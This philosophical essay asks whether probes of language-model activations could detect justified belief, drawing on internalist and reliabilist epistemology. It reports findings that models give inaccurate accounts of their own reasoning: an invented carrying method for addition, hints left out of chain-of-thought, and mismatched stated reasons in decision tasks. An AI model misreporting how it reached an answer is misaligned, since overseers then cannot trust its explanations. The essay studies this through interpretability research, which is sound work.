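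I think this reply answers the charge that internalism is inconsistent. But if Nour is justified because she has a hunch and no reason to distrust it, justification requires much less than BonJour thought. A model that gave the right year without any identifiable grounds might then be justified too, as long as nothing it represented counted against the answer.

Srinivasan also describes Radha, whose husband beats her and who believes that she deserves it. Everyone she trusts agrees, and careful reflection has led her to the same conclusion. Srinivasan says Radha's belief is excused but not justified. In ethics, likewise, a driver who runs over a dog while backing out carefully has an excuse but was not justified in killing it. Schwarz answers that internalists don't have to call Radha's belief justified, since hearing people defend a view is not always evidence for it.

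Externalists can use the same distinction to say that the model that learned from the forger had an excuse for believing 1871, though "excuse" is an odd word when nobody would blame the model. Stewart Cohen replied to this kind of move that externalists may use the word "justified" as they like, but that epistemologists care about whether a belief is reasonable. Reasonableness may not be what matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a model's answer, because a reasonable answer based on forged records is still likely to be wrong.

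### What counts as internal in a model

Activations are physically inside a model, but that doesn't make them internal in the epistemologist's sense, just as the acidity of blood isn't internal in that sense merely because blood is inside the body. Bartholain (2023) notes in *Externalist Internalism* that philosophers of mind use the word differently, calling a property internal if, roughly, a thing could have it even if nothing else existed.

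In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee (2001) prefer the mentalist version of internalism and argue for it with pairs of cases. Bob and Ray read the forecast in an air-conditioned lobby, and both come to believe that it is very warm today. Bob then goes outside and feels the heat, and his belief becomes better justified than Ray's. In another case, an expert and a novice have the same view of a woodpecker, but only the expert is justified in believing that it is a woodpecker, because only she knows what woodpeckers look like. In each of their examples, a mental difference accounts for the difference in justification, though they acknowledge that the pattern might have exceptions.

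Pasting the harbour records into one model's prompt but not another's is like sending Bob outside, because it brings a fact about the world into one of them. For a mentalist, though, the resulting activations matter only if they form a state that functions as evidence, such as a representation that the records give 1871. A tendency to continue "first lit in" with a year beginning with 18 is also physically inside the model, but it isn't a reason to believe anything, so a probe for justification would have to distinguish it from states that function as evidence.

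Mentalism faces a further difficulty, because some philosophers think that what a mental state is about depends on the thinker's surroundings. Suppose two islands have the same name and word-for-word identical lighthouse records, and a separate model is trained on each island's records. The models' activations are the same, but on this view their beliefs are about different lighthouses. The models would then differ mentally, so mentalism would no longer guarantee that their beliefs are equally justified. Bartholain asks whether an internalist about justification can consistently accept this view of mental states, and argues that it poses a problem for the claim that thinkers have ready access to those states.

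Memory is another hard case. Sally learned that broccoli is healthy from an unreliable tabloid but has forgotten where she read it. Feldman and Conee say that her belief is now justified, because she knows she is normally careful about her sources and has forgotten the one fact that counted against this belief. A language model is often in a similar position, since it can usually produce a fact without any record of which document it came from. But it may not have Sally's general reason to trust its memory. Unless the model has some evidence that it recalls such facts well, it is hard to see what present grounds an evidentialist could point to.

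### Can models report their own states?

For an accessibilist, a state that functions as evidence can justify a model's claim only if the model can become aware of that state. The natural test is whether the model can report it. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that models pass on information reliably but have no reflective justification for it. Experiments can test part of this argument.

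In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told models that someone might inject "thoughts" into their activations. On some trials, they added a pattern of activation that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters. On control trials, they added nothing. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, and some other models did so less often. In the successful trials, the model reported something unusual before the injection had affected its output in any way that could have revealed the concept, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own words.

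*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses the same kind of test. The prompt asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. A reply doesn't count as a correct identification if it says yes but names an unrelated concept, or if it denies having any thoughts to detect.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, studied an ordinary state instead of an artificial one. They asked 21 open models questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to sentences. If a model's answers drew on its own states, they should match its own probabilities better than those of another model with nearly the same knowledge. The researchers found no evidence of this closer match.

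These results are compatible, since a model may sometimes detect a strong disturbance in its activations and still have no special access to what it knows about grammar. Accessibilism requires access to everyday states like that knowledge, which serve as grounds for a belief. A model's failure to report a state doesn't prove that it lacks access, because accessibilists ask what a thinker could become aware of, and a better prompt or further training might enable the model to report more. But if a model misses four injections in five, accessibilists have little reason to count its activations in general as internal.

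### Evidence has to support the claim

Even if a probe could list everything a model has as evidence, the list would not show whether that evidence supports the answer. When someone believes one claim because of another, Feldman and Conee distinguish her justified starting belief from the fact that this belief supports her conclusion. That fact is not one of her internal states.

This doesn't refute internalism. If the support is a matter of logic, it holds in every possible situation, so two thinkers with the same evidence can't differ in what that evidence supports. But this does make justification harder to detect with a probe. Suppose a model represents that the lamp was first lit in the year the island's school burned down, and that the school burned down in 1871. Both facts might be easy to read from the model's activations. But the fact that together they imply the lamp was first lit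 in 1871 is not a further item in the activations, so the probe has to compute the implication itself or find a state in which the model has drawn the inference.

Whether the model must also draw the inference is open to dispute. In one of Feldman and Conee's examples, a teaching assistant and a beginner both know that a sentence is true, but only the assistant sees at once that certain other sentences follow from it. Only she is justified in believing those other sentences, because she has evidence that they follow. Feldman and Conee leave open whether a thinker also needs such evidence for very simple steps, such as going from "A and B" to "A". Researchers would have to settle this before labeling examples for a probe.

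Researchers would also need an account of what counts as support when an argument falls short of proof. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, some philosophers say that evidence must entail a belief to support it, others that it must make the belief probable, and others that the belief must be the best explanation of the evidence. Researchers who chose different accounts would label the same activations differently, and a probe would learn the account used to label its training data.

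Some accounts would also make justification depend on facts outside the thinker. Alvin Goldman suggested that the right rules for forming beliefs are those that lead to enough true beliefs. Which rules are right would then depend on facts about the world, even if the rules mention only internal states. Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is what she knows. The model that learned from the forger has seen only fakes, so it doesn't know what is in the lighthouse's records, and on Williamson's view it has less evidence than its twin. This is why Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Evidentialism and its Discontents* observes that evidentialism is compatible with both externalism and internalism.

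### How models' confidence responds to evidence

Researchers can also test whether a model is sensitive to the quality of its evidence without examining its internal states. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, questions with texts of varying quality and asked for an answer and a confidence level. Some texts were irrelevant because they belonged to other questions, some contradicted the good evidence, and some reached the right answer by luck, for instance through a guess or faulty arithmetic.

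| Text supplied | GPT-4o on science questions: confidence / accuracy | GPT-3.5 on arithmetic problems: confidence / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% / 73.0% | 74.0% / 7.8% |
| Good evidence | 98.6% / 91.5% | 99.8% / 95.1% |
| Irrelevant | 86.1% / 70.0% | 76.5% / 6.6% |
| Conflicting | 87.5% / 67.5% | 93.1% / 2.3% |
| Lucky | 90.2% / 88.0% | 98.8% / 84.3% |

Good evidence raised both confidence and accuracy, as it should. Irrelevant text lowered GPT-4o's confidence by about six points, though it should not have changed it. With conflicting text, GPT-3.5 became much more confident on the arithmetic problems while getting almost all of them wrong. It was also nearly as confident after faulty working as after sound working, so a probe that only recovered its confidence would hardly have distinguished the two. GPT-4o did better on arithmetic problems, with 83.0% confidence after faulty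 working and 99.1% after sound working.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models don't consistently follow Bayesian principles, on which evidence against a claim should lower confidence in it. The results for conflicting text support this conclusion less than they seem to, because the models reported confidence in whatever answer they gave, and the text could change that answer. Similarly, a student who trusts a misprinted textbook may reasonably be confident in the wrong answer.

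How far confidence should fall depends on how much one can trust the new information. In another example from Schwarz's reply to Srinivasan, Mary sees a statue that looks red. She thinks that one in a thousand red-looking things is really white under red light, so she is 99.9% confident that the statue is red. A gallery assistant then tells her that it is white. Suppose an assistant would say this about nine in ten white statues under red light, but only one in 10,000 red ones. The odds that the statue is red fall from 999 to 1 to about 1 to 9, so Mary's confidence should fall to about 10%. If the assistant would call every statue white, whatever its color, her confidence should not change.

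In a separate test, Kim and colleagues varied the strength of evidence that contained the right answer, for example by attributing it to a reputable source or to an anonymous post. The models stated higher confidence when the evidence was stronger, though their accuracy didn't always improve. This shows that they were somewhat sensitive to signs of quality, but not that any particular answer rested on the evidence supplied.

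### Good reasons that do no work

Feldman and Conee describe a case like that of Alice, who ignored her evidence about house prices and trusted a horoscope. In their case, Alfred is justified in believing p and in believing that if p then q, but he believes q only because he likes the sound of the sentence. His belief in q is not "well-founded", which is Feldman and Conee's version of doxastic justification. A person's belief is well-founded if it fits all her evidence and she holds it on the basis of evidence that supports it.

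Jonathan Schaffer turned this gap into a sceptical argument in 2010. Unlike Descartes's demon, which makes people's beliefs false, Schaffer's "debasing demon" can leave them true but makes people hold them on bad grounds while everything seems normal. Tana (2025), in *The Debasing Demon*, quotes Schaffer's example of someone who believes that he has hands because of a blind guess or wishful thinking, though it seems to him that he believes it because he can see them. He has the visual evidence, but his belief isn't based on it. If knowledge requires a belief to rest on good evidence, he doesn't know that he has hands. Schaffer argues that nobody has the infallible access to their own mind that would rule this out.

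Tana thinks the demon destroys propositional justification as well, because a reason a person can never use isn't available to her. Mikael Janvid holds that the demon attacks only doxastic justification. Janvid's view seems better for ordinary cases like Alfred's, since nothing stops Alfred from using his evidence tomorrow. They agree that the victim's belief isn't justified in the sense that knowledge requires.

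A researcher can do to a model roughly what the demon does to a person. She puts the harbour records in the prompt and, once the model has processed them, overwrites an activation in a later layer so that the model will answer "1871" whatever the records say. The model might still cite the records. A probe applied before the overwritten layer would show that the model had good evidence, and a truth probe applied after it might classify the answer as true. But the evidence would have played no part in producing the answer.

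The researcher is better placed than the demon's victim, however, because she can intervene on the model to see what its answer depends on.

### Testing what an answer rests on

In the simplest intervention, a researcher edits the context, changing 1871 to 1874 in the records, and runs the model again. If the answer changes to 1874, it depends on the records. If it stays at 1871, the model may not have used the records, or it may also have learned the date in training, as a person can have two sufficient reasons for one belief. The researcher can check this by repeating the test with an invented lighthouse, which can't have been in the training data.

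A researcher can find where in the model the answer depends on the records by intervening on activations. She runs the model on both versions of the records and saves its activations. She then runs it on the original version again, but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the altered run. If the answer switches to 1874, that activation carried information from the records to the answer. She can trace a route this information takes through the model by repeating the test at other layers and positions.

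An answer can depend on the records without being based on them. The model might copy any four-digit number in its prompt, in which case a telephone extension of 1874 would have had the same effect. Testing for this would help to show whether the model uses the records as evidence about the lighthouse. Philosophers also disagree about what basing is. On causal accounts, people hold a belief as a result of their reasons. On doxastic accounts, as Syndicate explains, the link is a further belief about how the evidence relates to the first belief. An intervention directly tests only for causal basing. On a doxastic account, a model that sincerely took the records to support 1871 might be basing its answer on them even if they had no effect on it. This seems too lenient, because the debasing demon's victims would then also count as basing their beliefs on good reasons.

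### Stated reasons and actual ones

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the model with an approximation built from more interpretable units, called features, and followed how these affected one another. They found two parallel routes. One used the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate a total near 92, while the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ended in 5. The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

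When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5. This explanation is a good justification of 95, and it probably resembles many explanations in the training text. But their tracing of the model's computation showed no sign that it had carried a 1.

This differs from Alfred's case because the model's actual method is also a good one. An evidentialist could say that the answer was well-founded and only the report was wrong. An accessibilist would be less satisfied, since the model apparently couldn't report what its answer was based on. Someone who relied on the explanation would be misled about when to trust the model, because a method that uses rough sizes and last digits can fail on sums where carrying would not.

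A model that writes out its reasoning before answering may avoid this problem if its answer depends on that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues tested for this dependence in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it and checking whether the answer changed. They found that the answer's dependence on the reasoning varied widely from task to task.

Even if the written reasoning affects the answer, it may omit other influences. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one option. When the hint changed the answer to the one it suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

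*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) measured how well newer models' stated reasons match their actual ones. The models chose between two options, such as two drugs, that each had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and named the attribute that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni used 400 such problems to estimate how much weight each model gave each attribute, then predicted its choices on 100 new problems from those weights.

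For example, suppose the weights are 1.5 for safety and 0.5 for efficacy, drug A is one level safer than drug B, and B is two levels more effective. Safety contributes 1.5 towards A and efficacy contributes 1.0 towards B. If the drugs are otherwise equal, the weights predict that the model will choose A, mainly because of safety.

Across four families of models, these predictions matched the choices 80.4% of the time, but the attribute the models named matched the estimated main reason only 61.0% of the time. This second rate was highest, at 85.2%, when GPT-5-mini used extended reasoning to choose between policies, and lowest, at 36.8%, when GPT-5-nano chose between software products without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning usually raised the rate, but lowered it for Ministral-3-14B. The models almost never named an attribute that Freedman and Toni had included because it was irrelevant,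 such as the thickness of the border on a drug's label.

Some of the mismatches may not be errors in the models' reports. The main reason is estimated with a simple formula that mispredicts one choice in five, and when two attributes have nearly equal weight, there may be no single main reason to report. To check the estimates in one setting, Freedman and Toni also removed an attribute, or set it to medium for both options, to see whether attributes they had ranked higher had a larger effect on the choice. This tests basing directly, without requiring the model to describe its reasons.

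A probe of a single state could in principle detect basing as well. When a frozen model runs normally, its state at the last token almost surely determines the whole prompt. The prompt and the weights together determine everything the model computes, including what it would have answered if the records had been different. But the probe would have to compute all this from one list of numbers, while a researcher can just change the records and rerun the model. If someone has overwritten the activations, the probe may fail even in principle, because a debasing demon could insert exactly the state the model would have reached by relying on its evidence.

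## The reliabilist view and the problem of saying which process counts

Process reliabilists think that a belief's justification depends on how reliably the process that formed it produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't give a reason for the belief. Rerunning a model with altered records can show that its answer depends on them, but not that relying on such records is a reliable way to get lighthouse dates right.

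### Goldman's theory

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) argued that earlier principles of justification fail because they ignore what causes a belief. For example, some philosophers had suggested that a belief is justified if it couldn't possibly be false. A complicated mathematical truth meets that condition, but someone who believes it because of confused reasoning or a hasty guess isn't justified.

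He then compared the causes of unjustified beliefs with the causes of justified ones. Wishful thinking, hunches, confused reasoning and hasty generalisation often produce false beliefs, while perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection mostly produce true ones. More reliable processes also seem to justify beliefs more strongly. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing it is one than someone who glimpses it from far away, and beliefs based on a good look are more often true.

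The theory is appealing largely because of this match. It also explains justification in terms of truth, causes and frequencies, without using words such as "evidence" or "reason" that would themselves need explaining. Goldman doesn't require a process to be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. He gives no minimum success rate, because he thinks the ordinary concept of justification is vague on this point.

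Reasoning and memory need a different standard, since even excellent reasoning can't be expected to turn false premises into true conclusions. Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. His theory, before some later refinements, has two clauses:

- If a process takes no beliefs as inputs, as in perception, the belief it produces is justified if the process is reliable.
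- If a process works on earlier beliefs, as in reasoning and memory, the belief it produces is justified if the process is conditionally reliable and the earlier beliefs were justified.

On Goldman's theory, whether a belief is justified depends on its history. Sally learned from a tabloid that broccoli is healthy and then forgot where she had read it. According to Feldman and Conee, she is now justified. Goldman holds that memory only passes on the justification a belief started with, so if she wasn't justified in trusting the tabloid, she still isn't justified in her belief. But a person who has forgotten excellent evidence remains justified, even if she can't say why she holds the belief. Language models are often in the same position, so the theory suits them.

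The two clauses also imply that Norman's clairvoyant belief is justified, because his power is completely reliable. Many philosophers count this against reliabilism. Lyons notes in *Algorithm and Parameters* that some reliabilists trust general principles, such as that justification must be conducive to truth, more than verdicts about cases like Norman's.

### What is inside a model and what isn't

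To apply the theory to a model, we have to distinguish a process token, its type, and the type's reliability. The process token is the particular chain of computations that led from one prompt to one answer. It happens entirely inside the model, and researchers can record all of it, which nobody can do for a human brain. The process type is a repeatable kind that the token belongs to, and we need a theory to say which kind matters. The type's reliability is how often processes of that type give true answers, which depends on the environment.

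A probe could therefore identify at most the type of process that produced a claim. Suppose a probe can distinguish office-holders' names that a model recalled from names it guessed. To determine whether the recalled answers are justified, someone still has to check a sample of them against official lists, and check again after the next election. Researchers could store the resulting accuracy rate with the probe, but they couldn't have read it from the activations.

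Goldman decided, with some hesitation, to count only events inside the thinker as part of the process, because justification seems to depend on how well the thinker handles the information she receives. The lighthouse model that learned from the forger processed its text exactly as the other model did. If the relevant type of process is "picking up a date from many matching documents", and most such documents are genuine, then both models used a reliable process and, surprisingly, both are justified. If forgeries were common, the process would be unreliable and neither model would be justified.

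A reliabilist who thinks only the honest twin is justified must either define the type of process more narrowly, for example as "picking up a date from this archive", or count the documents as part of the process. Reliabilists also disagree about which environment matters, partly because of cases where a demon deceives someone about everything. So externalism by itself doesn't settle whether the forger's model is justified.

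### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Some internal states seem to indicate what kind of process a model is using. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation vector into a few features from a large learned set.

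One feature was active mostly on known names, such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another mostly on unknown ones, such as the invented player Wilson Brown and "20 Angry Men". The same two features distinguished known from unknown players, films, cities and songs.

These features affected what the models did. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of the smaller model, it refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the known-name feature instead, the model made up facts about Wilson Brown, whom it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Strengthening the unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, so they extracted less information about it.

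A probe could use such features to tell whether a model recognises a name. But Ferrando and colleagues had to check the model's answers against Wikidata, a public database, to label names as known or unknown. A model can also recognise a name and still get the facts wrong. In a separate test on questions that a chat model didn't refuse, the researchers found a feature linked to uncertainty that separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.73.

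### When recall goes wrong

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers about people more closely. They asked LLaMA-3-8B to complete 12,293 sentences, each about someone's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. The model got 3,506 right and 8,787 wrong.

The researchers wanted to know which wrong answers came from something the model associated with the person. In one of their examples, a model might give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. He was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears near "Chicago" in the training text. If a model has no information about a person, it might instead give "Portland" only because it is a plausible city.

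The researchers sorted the errors by how much each answer relied on the name of the person in the sentence. In a language model, attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. When the model completes a sentence about a person, attention carries information from the name to the last token, where the model produces its answer. They blocked this route and compared the model's probabilities for the next token before and after. A large change meant that the answer had relied heavily on the name.

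They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 bits for identical probabilities to 1 bit for probabilities with no overlap. Suppose only two answers are possible. If blocking attention lowers the probability of one of them from 90% to 10%, the divergence is about 0.53 bits, while a drop from 30% to 25% gives only about 0.002 bits.

The researchers used the average divergence for the correct answers as a cut-off. They called the 1,406 errors above it associated hallucinations and the other 7,381 errors unassociated hallucinations. They then tested how well various detectors could separate each group of errors from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA.

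| What the detector used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| The person's popularity on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every detector did well on unassociated errors and much worse on associated ones. The same was true in a second model, Mistral-7B, where the probe of the last token scored 0.92 and 0.63 respectively.

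Training the model to refuse gave a similar result. When the researchers trained it to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but when they trained it to refuse questions that had led to associated errors, it refused only 33% of new ones. The model trained on unassociated errors refused 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly, so it hardly distinguished these two groups.

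Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether what it recalls is true. The conclusion needs the word "mainly" because an AUROC of 0.69 is clearly better than chance, and a different probe might do better still. Some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers comes from the sorting, which selected errors that relied on the name about as much as correct answers do. The researchers acknowledge this, but they found the same similarity when they altered the activations at the name and at the last token, which the sorting hadn't used.

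Failing to tell correct answers from associated errors is a problem for truth probes, but a reliabilist could deny that it is a mistake about justification. If both come from the same process, and that process is reliable enough, then the errors are justified too. Whether the process is reliable enough depends on which process it is, and that is very hard to say.

### The maple tree

In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe Smith, who has good eyesight and knows a lot about trees. She looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes there is a maple tree near the house. Her belief is plainly justified, so reliabilists have to say that it came from a reliable process.

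The chain of events from the light striking the tree to Smith's belief happened only once. Reliability is a tendency, so it belongs to types of process, and this chain is an instance of many types. They include forming a belief by sight, classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction. People usually do the last of these badly because most solid obstructions, unlike windows, are opaque. These types differ widely in reliability, so reliabilists face the generality problem of saying which one determines whether Smith's belief is justified.

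Goldman had already noticed the problem of saying which process counts in 1979. He pointed out that a type of process so narrow that it has only one instance is either completely reliable or completely unreliable, depending on whether that one belief is true. He suggested that the relevant types should work on inputs with any content. This would exclude "believing whatever the Pope asserts", which wouldn't justify a belief even if the Pope were infallible. But he admitted that he couldn't give an exact rule for choosing the type.

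Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution:

- It must be principled. Choosing a type for each case to fit the verdict one already wants would be like saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins races and deciding which type that is after the race.
- It must give defensible verdicts, so that the reliability of the chosen types roughly matches how justified the beliefs are.
- It must stay true to the spirit of reliabilism. A theory with just two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", would be evidentialism under another name.

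Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution to the generality problem "worse than bleak". They are evidentialists, so this conclusion favors their own view, but Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, note that reliabilists also regard the problem as one of the main challenges to their theory.

### One answer with four success rates

The same problem arises for a single answer in Cheang and colleagues' data. Suppose LLaMA names a film star's mother, and blocking attention to the star's name greatly changes the model's probabilities. The researchers sorted people into three popularity groups by Wikipedia page views. Suppose the star is in the most popular group. The answer then belongs to at least four types.

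| Type of process | Correct answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answering any of the questions | 3,506 of 12,293 | 29% |
| Answering about a very popular person | 52 of every 100 | 52% |
| Answering by drawing on the person's name | 3,506 of 4,912 | 71% |
| Answering about a very popular person by drawing on the name | 52 of every 66 | 79% |

The model's activations are the same whichever of the four types we pick, but the choice can change whether this answer is justified. If a process has to be right three times out of four to justify a belief, only the last type makes it justified. Three of the four do if a process only has to be right more often than not.

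The last two figures are too high because the researchers used the blocking test to sort only the errors. The table counts every correct answer as drawing on the name, but some must fall below the cut-off, which was the average for correct answers. If half of the correct answers did, the 71% would drop to 1,753 out of 3,159, or about 55%, and the 79% would drop to 65%. The other 1,753 correct answers would belong with the unassociated errors, and that type of process would be right about 19% of the time. Measuring these rates properly would require sorting every answer by the same test.

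One could also divide the answers further, for example by whether the question was about a mother or a date of birth, and keep dividing until a type contained only this answer.

### Types from common sense

Perhaps no rule is needed, because people already agree on how to classify processes. Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, draws on psychological research into how people name things. Most people shown a kitchen chair call it a chair rather than a piece of furniture or a kitchen chair. "Chair" is broad enough to be economical and narrow enough to be informative, since it implies that the thing has a seat and people can sit on it.

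Olsson expects the same of beliefs. If Wilma is looking at a tree in broad daylight, people will think of her as seeing a tree, and they will think of seeing as reliable. He proposes an experiment in which two groups watch film clips of people forming beliefs. One group would judge whether each belief is justified, and the other whether the person formed it in a reliable way. He predicts that their verdicts would largely match.

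Goldman raised a difficult case. John sees someone partly hidden from view and believes that she is Susan. Seeing is reliable, but seeing something partly hidden is not. Yet if only her body is hidden and John can see her face, the process seems reliable again, and further details could keep reversing the verdict. Conee and Feldman object that everyday types of process are too broad anyway. A quick glance is enough to justify believing that there is a tree in the garden, but not that it has exactly 4,000 leaves.

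Agreement seems even less likely for language models, because people have few settled words for what a model does. Some people might describe all 12,293 of LLaMA's answers as "the AI answering a question", a process that is right 29% of the time. Others would distinguish remembering from making things up. Lyons adds that a theory of how people judge justification is different from a theory of which beliefs are justified. Even if everyone classified LLaMA's answers the same way, they could all be wrong about which ones were justified.

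### Types from statistics

James Beebe proposed choosing the process type statistically. As Dutant and Olsson explain, his rule starts with all the processes that solve the same problem by the same procedure in the same kind of mind. It then divides this class by any factor that changes the probability of a true belief, and stops when no further division would change that probability. For vision, lighting is one such factor, but the day of the week presumably isn't.

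Dutant and Olsson prove that this rule either fails to select a type or makes reliability the same thing as truth. For example, LLaMA supposedly drew on the person's name in 4,912 answers, 71% of which were correct. One factor that changes the probability of a correct answer is whether the answer is correct. Dividing the class by that factor gives one part that is always right and another that is never right. The same happens to any class that mixes true and false beliefs. Every true belief, even a lucky guess, then comes from a perfectly reliable type, and every false belief comes from a completely unreliable one.

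They also consider repairing the rule so that it counts only factors that move the success rate across a threshold, or that change it by some minimum amount. But dividing beliefs into true and false ones produces success rates of 100% and 0%, so this division would still count under any reasonable version of either repair.

Banning factors that refer to the truth of the belief looks more promising, but it can still count beliefs formed by poor methods as justified. Suppose Smith calls every tree with biggish leaves a maple. Her method is poor, but it does well when there are maples nearby, and "with maples nearby" doesn't mention whether her belief is true. The rule would therefore tend to count her belief as justified whenever she happened to be near maples. Similarly, a model that answers every question about a person's mother by naming the most famous woman associated with that person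 will do well on people with famous mothers, but its method is no better in those cases than in any others.

The way process types are defined matters for anyone building a probe. If researchers trained a probe to predict whether answers are correct and used its output to define those types, they would still be measuring truth rather than justification.

### Algorithms and parameters

Lyons looks to psychology, which already distinguishes mental processes by their algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that turn inputs into outputs. Two people might use different algorithms to work out 7 times 8, one recalling the answer from a memorised table and the other adding 7 eight times. Psychologists likewise think that people read words aloud in two ways, by recognising the whole word or by converting its letters into sounds.

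Classifying processes by algorithm alone is too broad, because someone might use the same algorithm drunk or sober. Lyons therefore adds parameters, which are general psychological variables, such as attention, mood or the contrast of an image, that have lawlike effects on how the algorithm runs. Two processes belong to the same type only if they use the same algorithm with the same parameter values.

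For Smith, the type would be something like visual recognition of natural objects, with particular values for parameters such as the size and contrast of the image on her retina and the sharpness of her eyesight. The window doesn't matter unless the glass distorts what she sees. The day of the week isn't a parameter because no psychological law includes it. The truth of her belief isn't one either, because it doesn't affect how she processes the image.

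Lyons uses a test based on damage to the underlying mechanism to stop algorithms from being divided endlessly by subject. If no injury could destroy a person's ability to recognise dogs without also destroying her ability to recognise cats, the two abilities use the same algorithm. So someone who uses a single algorithm to identify birds may be equally justified about every species, even if she gets some species wrong far more often than others. Some reliabilists reject this conclusion. Lyons defends it with the example of a person who "multiplies" by adding. Her belief that 2 × 2 is 4 is correct, but it is no better justified than her other answers.

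Circuit analysis, which traces how the parts of a model work together to produce an output, could in principle supply what this approach needs. Researchers at Anthropic identified an algorithm when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Ferrando and colleagues found that the Gemma models recall facts in stages. Early attention gathers a name into its last token, and later attention extracts the relevant fact and moves it to the end of the prompt. The features for known and unknown names would be good candidates for parameters, because they affect this process across players, films, cities and songs. Researchers can also run the damage test directly by disabling part of a model and checking which abilities it loses.

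An example from Conee and Feldman shows why the intermediate steps matter. Smith recognises an elm by the tiny notches on its leaves. Jones counts the notches, divides by six and gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because he believes, for no good reason, that nine is the magic number for elms. Conee and Feldman use the example against a rule that classifies each process by its exact causes. Only elms have leaves like that, so under this rule both processes are perfectly reliable. On Lyons's approach, Jones is using a general algorithm that would go wrong on many other trees. If a language model reached its answer the way Jones does, researchers might be able to find the division by six in its internal states.

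The approach is difficult to apply to language models, though. Lyons can rely on decades of research into which human processes are distinct, but there is no comparable body of established laws for language models. The damage test may also give unclear results. If disabling one part of a model removes 80% of its ability to name people's fathers and 40% of its ability to name their mothers, it isn't obvious whether the model uses one algorithm or two for these tasks.

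Many parameters also vary continuously, so hardly any two answers will have exactly the same values. Lyons replies that reliability concerns how often a process would succeed, not just how often it has, and that one could group nearby values if necessary. Researchers would have to group values to measure a success rate, because they need a reasonable number of actual answers. Their choice of groups would affect the result, just as Cheang and colleagues' choice of cut-off determined which errors counted as associated.

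Conee and Feldman object to using psychological types at all, because one process can belong to several equally real types at once. Similarly, someone who heats a pot of water at sea level until it boils is boiling water at that pressure, boiling water, and boiling a liquid. Lyons avoids this problem by always classifying a process by the narrowest algorithm together with all its parameters. Of the proposals so far, his seems the best suited to models, because it classifies processes by their computational steps, which researchers can inspect. Lyons deliberately leaves open which environment to measure reliability in.

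### A narrower range of cases

One could also keep the process type broad and measure its reliability over fewer cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, a process's success across all or many of its uses, from local reliability, its success in situations related to the one in question.

AI systems give a reason to prefer local reliability. Suppose an app that labels photographs is right about 95% of ordinary pictures but usually wrong about vehicles lying on their sides. Someone who sees only the labels and believes them goes through the same mental steps each time, so on Lyons's approach her beliefs probably all belong to one type. Over all possible images, most of which are meaningless noise, the app is very unreliable. Yet when it correctly labels an ordinary picture of a bus, it seems wrong to say that she can't be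 justified in believing the label. Some philosophers would therefore measure the app's reliability only over similar pictures and similar labels.

For LLaMA's answer about the film star's mother, this would mean looking at its answers about the mothers of other film stars. Researchers might find comparable cases automatically by using a probe to look for answers with similar activations, then check those answers against a reference work to calculate the success rate.

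The person who multiplies by adding is a problem for this proposal too. If the range includes only 2 × 2, her method is perfectly reliable. A defender can reply that the range must have some minimum size, and that nobody may choose it by looking at where the method succeeds. That rules out a range of only 2 × 2, but it doesn't settle how large the range should be. LLaMA, for example, was right 52% of the time about people in the most popular group, 5% of the time about people in the least popular group, and 29% of the time overall. Choosing between these ranges is as hard as choosing between types.

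### Labelling examples for a probe

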